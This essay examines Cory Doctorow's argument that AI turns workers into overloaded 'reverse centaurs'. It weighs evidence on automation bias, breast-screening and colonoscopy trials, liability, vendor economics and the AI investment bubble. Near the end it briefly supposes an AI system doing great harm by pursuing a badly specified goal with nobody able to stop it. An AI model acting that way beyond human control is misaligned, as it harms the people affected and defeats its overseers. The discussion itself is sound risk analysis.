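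The lawyer example is closer to real events. A lawyer who has a chatbot format a brief is a centaur, while junior lawyers and paralegals who must write briefs at inhuman speed are reverse centaurs, likely to file citations that a chatbot invented. Doctorow links to a database of such cases. But a citation is easy to look up, so a lawyer who files a false one has usually skipped the check, perhaps for lack of time. The senior partner who set the deadline may also have signed the brief, in which case the blame falls on the right person.

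Doctorow defines professionals as people whose code of conduct requires them to refuse harmful orders. That duty gives therapists and lawyers grounds that warehouse pickers lack for rejecting an impossible caseload. It also makes professionals convenient to blame, because they can lose their licences.

### How checkers respond to wrong answers

The best evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes comes from medicine. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, but a person can be fully alert and still defer to the machine.

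In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists didn't have to keep up with a machine's pace, and the errors were frequent, so the result suggests deference more than fading attention. The experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists go wrong in practice, where the software errs much less often.

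A smaller study comes closer to Doctorow's concern about vigilance. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the software missed when they worked without AI, and 39% when they worked with it. They apparently took the lack of a prompt to mean there was no cancer. The researchers deliberately included many software errors, so this study is also little guide to how often this happens in ordinary screening.

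Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Doctors also defer to people. When researchers gave them the same wrong advice, it harmed their accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

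### Checking that works

Doctorow's October 2024 post calls the human in the loop a "false promise", but it opens with an operator who does the job well. The Internet Archive, a digital library, uses AI to find the first, last and contents pages of journals on microfiche, and an operator checks its choices. Mistakes do little harm, and the operator can see at a glance whether a page is a title page.

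Checking can also work when the stakes are high, as in breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software sent higher-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and according to Sánchez it cut reading workload by 44%.

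The final results include cancers that appeared between screening rounds, to show whether the lighter checking had missed more of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result meets the trial's standard for AI being no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

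Doctorow's example of two radiologists leaves out an arrangement like this one, which was more accurate and took less work. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Out of every 100 mammograms, about 90 needed one reading and 10 needed two, which makes 110 readings instead of 200. That accounts for almost all of the reduction in work without anyone having to read faster. A hospital could still use the time saved to give each radiologist a heavier load, and the trial doesn't show how that would affect accuracy. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

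Other screening studies also found higher detection with AI. Germany's programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a Korean study in which each mammogram had only one reader, as in the arrangement Doctorow criticises. Detection was 13.8% higher when that reader had AI support.

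Using AI for a second opinion also works. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high enough risk score, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. AI help doesn't always slow doctors down, either. In a reader study cited by *ESR Essentials*, accuracy rose slightly with AI, while the average reading time went from 146 seconds to 149.

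These trials compare people using AI with people working without it, which is the comparison that matters for patients. Commenting on Doctorow's October post, the education blogger Stephen Downes similarly wrote that humans were "wildly imperfect before AI as well". Radiologists had to search for rare cancers long before AI, and screening programmes dealt with the problem by having two people read each image.

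Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can check its output easily, such as a marked spot on an image. A full diagnosis is harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making it. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't benefit from much of what the model got right, which is a different failure from the one that worries Doctorow. Sánchez's explanation is untested, but it would also fit the microfiche operator, who can check easily, and the code reviewer, who often can't.

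### Whether checkers lose their skill

A checker may also get worse at the underlying job. Doctorow wrote in October 2024 that experts who review conclusions get out of practice at reaching them. His 2026 book cites a study of Polish endoscopists in its discussion of automation blindness, but the study measured how doctors performed when the AI was off, so it is evidence about their skill rather than about how closely they monitor a machine.

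Zhou (2025) summarises the study, from *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, and compared 795 from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

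The study was observational, so something else may have changed, such as how long the doctors spent looking, which the study didn't report. The mix of men and women doesn't explain the drop, because men, who are more likely to have adenomas, made up a larger share of the later group. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

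A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their lasting gain nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

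Timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The two studies also counted different things, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish timing is more relevant to Doctorow's reverse centaur, because her employer never takes the machine away.

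### Where the blame lands

The last step of the argument has much less evidence behind it. Sánchez writes that a doctor may be liable both for following an AI's wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. In September 2026 the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

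Blame could fall on different parties in these cases. The health service generally pays the compensation for negligence in its hospitals, so a hospital that overloads its checker doesn't escape the cost. But a referral to the General Medical Council threatens the doctor's career, not those of the managers who set her workload. Doctorow's crumple zone describes the referral better than the compensation.

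Law can also affect how a checker works before anything goes wrong. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that law already influences whether organisations keep a person in the loop, often with bad results. A rule that requires only a human signature gives an employer no reason to allow the checker more than 28.8 seconds to sign.

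## The argument that employers will buy AI that cannot do the job

Doctorow argues that sales pitches persuade employers to replace skilled staff with a machine and one overloaded checker, even if the results are worse. "AI can't do your job", he wrote in March 2025, but "an AI salesman" can "convince your boss to fire you" and give the work to a chatbot that can't do it. In that post the boss was the United States, the workers were federal employees and the salesman was Elon Musk. Musk was then the public face of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which was speeding up the rollout of an AI tool while it cut jobs.

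Doctorow worried most about software that decides who gets food stamps, veterans' benefits, a visa, bail or parole. Such a system is trained on past decisions, including biased ones. If officials approve its recommendations too quickly to question them, those approvals become new training data and strengthen the bias. He compared the result to asbestos in the government's walls, which nobody can disturb later without making people ill.

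The example fits the slogan poorly. Doctorow casts Musk as both the salesman and the kind of boss who falls for the pitch, and Musk's team was cutting jobs anyway. When a boss has already decided to cut staff, AI may be the excuse rather than the cause.

Private employers are a better test. Applied to them, the slogan combines four claims:

- AI does the work worse than the people it replaces.
- AI companies and their investors need the promise of saved wages.
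- Bosses want to believe that promise, above all about workers who can refuse orders.
- Bosses dismiss people because of the promise, without waiting to see how the software performs.

### The radiology deal

In a December 2025 lecture at the University of Washington in Seattle, Doctorow gave a numerical example of how AI vendors pitch to employers. He drew the lecture from the manuscript of his 2026 book, according to the announcement reposted by Pam (2025) in *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. In a passage quoted by Miessler (2025) in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, a vendor tells a hospital to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, which saves $20 million a year. The vendor takes $10 million and the hospital keeps the rest. Willison posted the general version, in which your boss keeps half your salary and gives the other half to the AI company.

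The hospital can profit from the deal even if the software is worse than the radiologists. It is $10 million a year ahead before counting mistakes, so it gains as long as the extra mistakes cost it less than that. If those mistakes do $30 million of harm and the hospital bears a quarter of it in compensation and lost business, the hospital loses $7.5 million and still comes out $2.5 million ahead. Patients, their families and insurers bear the other $22.5 million. The harm exceeds the full $20 million saved in wages by $10 million, so society loses at least that much, even if the software costs nothing to run and the radiologists immediately find equally valuable work.

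On these numbers, a hospital manager could buy the software knowing exactly how bad it was, so the salesman doesn't have to fool anyone. Doctorow (2026) makes a similar point in *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, where he says the premise of the whole industry is that monopolies and cartels can make their products worse without suffering for it. Patients with no other hospital nearby can't go elsewhere, but they can sue, and lawsuits over a few missed cancers might quickly use up the $10 million.

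The vendor's fee is also far higher than the tens of thousands of dollars a year that each radiology tool costs, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*. At $50,000 apiece, $10 million would buy 200 of them. Most of these tools look for only one condition. Miriam Bredella, a bone radiologist at New York University, watched a demonstration in which the software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it hadn't been trained on. A hospital that bought such tools would still need people to look for everything else.

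If a vendor did offer software that could do most of the work, a lower price would make dismissing staff more tempting. At a fee of $1 million, the hospital would still gain as long as errors cost it less than $19 million.

Doctorow doesn't deny that AI can help doctors. When a Democracy Now! interviewer told him that leading cancer specialists want AI to augment medical staff rather than replace them, he answered "Totally", then turned to how much the industry has spent. He argues that nobody invests on that scale to make radiology more accurate and more expensive.

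### What the investors paid for

In the same interview, Doctorow said that the industry had spent $1.4 trillion on AI, twice the total when he wrote the book a year earlier. He thinks only wages could repay that much, and a rough calculation shows why. A 10% annual return would be $140 billion. If AI companies collected half of a $100,000 salary for each dismissed worker, and their software cost nothing to run, employers would have to dismiss 2.8 million workers to provide that return.

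Doctorow was calling AI a bubble long before spending reached this level. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) pointed to the AI billboards along the highway through Silicon Valley and to business plans that mentioned AI even though the businesses didn't use it. *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (Doctorow, 2025) later blamed the bubble on monopolies, which have few customers left to win and need another reason for investors to expect growth. Suppose investors pay $10 for each dollar of annual profit at a mature company and $30 at one they expect to grow. A firm earning $1 billion a year would then be worth $20 billion more if it persuaded them it would grow. The book's example is General Motors, an old carmaker whose self-driving unit, Cruise, made it look like a technology company.

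Investors needn't believe the software works. In *Model collapse*, Doctorow (2026) compares them to someone betting that the podcaster Joe Rogan can sell millions of dollars' worth of peptides to desperate young men. That investor cares about whether the product will sell. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), Doctorow adds that financiers like AI for its potential to replace expertise with money. A drug company, for example, would no longer have to woo the only pharmacologist who understands some narrow field.

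The bubble argument includes a forecast that now looks doubtful. At Cornell University in September 2025, a student asked Doctorow whether he was saying that seven AI companies, which made up a third of the stock market, had no way to become profitable, and he said yes. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times as much as a year before. It had an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. Anthropic is only one company and may not be among his seven, but its results make it hard to say that selling AI can't be profitable.

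Other figures in the same filing support his worry about a crash. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its growth slowed from about 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. If growth stops early, Anthropic won't be able to pay for all that computing, and its suppliers will have built more than it can buy. Doctorow says in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* that the big AI companies "endlessly pass around the same $100bn IOU", and such arrangements would spread the losses.

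Revenue doesn't establish whether the product is any good, because Doctorow predicts that bad software will sell well too. Renewals would be better evidence, since a customer who has used a product for two years knows what it does. The revenue also doesn't show that vendors depend on customers firing workers. A company that pays for AI to help the programmers it already has adds to Anthropic's sales without saving anything on wages.

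### Why bosses would believe it

In his January 2026 post on the professions, Doctorow gives two reasons why bosses are such easy targets. The first, which is partly a joke, is that a boss who mostly answers email and delegates tasks has a job that AI probably can do, and so overestimates what it can do for everyone else. The second is that bosses enjoy the thought of losing workers who talk back. At a film studio, for example, writers tell an executive that his notes are foolish, while a chatbot follows the same notes without objecting and produces a terrible script. Doctorow applies this to programmers, who could once tell their bosses in company-wide meetings that a strategy was stupid, and to anyone who might join a union.

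By November, Doctorow had a historical precedent, which he describes in *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (2026). The consultant Frederick Winslow Taylor sent young men with stopwatches into factories to time each task and prescribe the "correct" movements, without asking the workers why they did things as they did. Doctorow says that the quotas were impossible, that injuries and unrest rose and that the businesses suffered, but that owners kept paying because they liked seeing an obedient workforce. However, if Taylor's methods raised output at some of those factories, their owners were also paying for higher output.

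This account of bosses is hard to reconcile with the radiology deal. Taylor's clients damaged their own firms, whereas the hospital profits from worse work because most of the harm falls on other people. A firm that damages itself should eventually lose money to competitors that didn't make the same purchase, if it has any competitors, but one that passes the damage on to its patients can carry on indefinitely. Doctorow uses both explanations, though they lead to different predictions about whether employers will change their minds.

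A third explanation comes from Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant whose essay Doctorow summarised in August. Suresh argues that executives can't admit how little AI has achieved, because an executive who did so would be calling the others liars or incompetents and might lose his job. They could be honest only if they all confessed at once. According to *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026), Suresh bases this on hundreds of private conversations and on his firm's work, in which he has seen no successful corporate AI project in a year and a half. In one case, a division rebuilt its software for AI agents, found that only ten people had used the result, and then started another project for agents.

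The success rate of zero that Suresh reports may partly reflect which companies hire his firm, since those that run software projects well have less need of it. He also says that most companies are terrible at software projects in general, so some of these failures may have little to do with AI. His account of the incentives is more convincing than this figure, and it would explain how a boss could keep praising a tool that he privately knew was useless.

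### Whether AI can do the job

In the Seattle lecture, Doctorow said that all AI does is "calculate the most probable word to go next". Miessler, a technology writer who admires the reverse-centaur metaphor, thinks this shows that Doctorow completely misunderstands what AI is and where it is going. He compares Doctorow to people who said in the 1990s that the internet would come to nothing.

The description is roughly right about how a language model produces text, but it doesn't limit what the text can contain. A program that reliably guesses the next line of a correct proof has to do something that works as mathematics. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked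 the proof. Later that summer, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) still ranked AI models well below experienced mathematicians and listed an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis among the models' recent efforts. An AI-assisted proof of that hypothesis followed in November.

In *Separable*, Doctorow (2026) counts the mathematical results among the "extremely flash demos" that AI companies put on to keep investors' money coming. He may be right about why the companies publicise them, but a proof used as advertising can still be correct.

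Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because experts can check a proof and nobody is harmed while they do. Programming is closer to an ordinary job. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether the person in charge of a project would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison that November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

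These figures support "AI can't do your job" only in a narrow sense, because an employer can cut staff without software that does a whole job. Suppose ten programmers share the work equally and AI takes over 30% of it, including the checking. Seven people can do the rest. The software couldn't have replaced any one of the ten, yet three of them can lose their jobs with no drop in quality. Those three would keep their jobs only if the company had more work for them.

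Doctorow has become more generous about the technology, at least in places. In a 2026 issue of Pluralistic, he grants that chatbots give skilled programmers very useful output, along with errors that take skill to find, and mentions that he uses one to check his spelling. In *Textured*, Doctorow (2026) still insists that a language model just guesses words, but calls how well this works the most exciting thing about it. The tagline of *Personal computing* (Doctorow, 2026) is "Vibe coding fixes all the things", followed by a question about where the next open-source developers will come from. Vibe coding means getting a chatbot to write a program from a description. In July, he was still writing that AI can't do the jobs it is replacing.

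*The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), Quillette's review of the book, calls language models incredibly useful, even astonishing, but says they aren't thinking about anything. An employer deciding whether to cut staff only has to consider whether the models are useful.

### The missing count of dismissals

Doctorow offers the least evidence for the last step of the argument, in which the promise of AI leads employers to dismiss workers. In his August 2026 post, he treats it as known that bosses have fired people and replaced them with AI that is "demonstrably not able" to do their work, but he doesn't count the dismissals or the failures. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) mentions San Francisco advertisements urging employers to stop hiring humans, and workers bracing for layoffs "blamed on AI". That wording leaves open whether AI is the real cause.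 A company with falling sales has a reason to blame AI for its layoffs, because investors prefer a modern company to a shrinking one.

Rehirings would only partly support Doctorow's argument. If a hospital fired its radiologists and then rehired them because the software couldn't do the job, that would also show that the hospital had to bear the cost of the software's mistakes, which it avoids in the profitable version of the deal. If the hospital never rehired anyone, the software might be good, or its mistakes might be harming other people instead of the hospital. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the quality of the work before and after the dismissals. The breast-screening trials made a similar comparison for AI-supported reading, but none of them tested a hospital that had fired nine-tenths of its radiologists.

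### Catastrophe as a sales pitch

Doctorow also thinks warnings that AI could destroy humanity help to sell it, because they imply that software so powerful can easily do a job like answering customers' emails. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, describes him as alert to the industry's circular financing but not alarmed by AI as an existential threat. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, mocks companies that recruit sales staff while panicking that their product has a 10% chance of ending humanity.

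Doctorow (2026) was more careful five days later in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, where he accepts that some executives believe these warnings and are terrified. He says they share their boardrooms with cynics who use the fear to make "modestly useful utility software" sound like something that could replace every worker.

Neither group's motives can show whether the danger is real. A company may profit from a true warning, just as a smoke alarm maker profits from fires. In the book, Doctorow also argues that more computing power won't turn a word-guessing program into a conscious superintelligence, any more than a horse will foal a locomotive. But a system could do great harm without being conscious, by pursuing a badly specified goal or helping someone who meant harm, if nobody could stop it. The horse comparison also relies on a fixed limit to what word-guessing can do, which the year's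 results in mathematics have made much harder to defend.

Doctorow's own analysis gives a reason to take the risk of catastrophe more seriously. An organisation that has fired its experts and left one exhausted person to approve a machine's decisions is badly placed to notice errors, whether a missed tumour or something far larger. He could still be right that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but he would have to show it from what AI systems can and can't do.

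### Popping the bubble

Doctorow wants people to burst the AI bubble as soon as possible, because it will do more damage the larger it grows. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the interviewer summarizes his view that the only solution is to pop the bubble and salvage what remains. He tries to do this by attacking the beliefs that keep money flowing in, starting with the "myth" that AI can do your job. In the lecture, he said the bubble would leave behind cheap processors, programmers who are good at applied statistics, and open-source models that run on ordinary computers.

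That list creates a problem for the remedy. Cheap processors and free models would cut the price of automation, and in the radiology deal a lower fee lets the hospital tolerate worse mistakes. A crash would get rid of the salesman and his investors' money, but it could also make automation a better deal for the boss. Doctorow might reply that few bosses would seek out such software without a sales pitch. This is plausible for bosses who bought it out of vanity, but those who calculated the savings would still have a reason to want it.

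Miessler goes further, arguing that most jobs are going away permanently and that Doctorow harms people by encouraging them to wait for AI to blow over. He sees the reverse centaur as a stage on the way to that loss. In his example, a delivery driver first drives a mostly automated van, then helps it a little, and finally loses the job to a robot. Over the past year, he has been right about how fast AI would improve. But he offers no evidence that most jobs will disappear, and Google DeepMind's programmers still have to give AI a good deal of help.

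Suppose the radiology software becomes as good as the people it replaces. The hospital keeps its full $10 million a year, the vendor gets the same, patients are no worse off, and the radiologists lose $20 million a year in wages. In this case the slogan is false, and the boss who believed the salesman made a sound decision. Doctorow's older question about whom the technology serves still applies, because the hospital and the vendor take the whole gain. But the radiologists would find it harder to change this than in his version, because the hospital would never need to rehire them.
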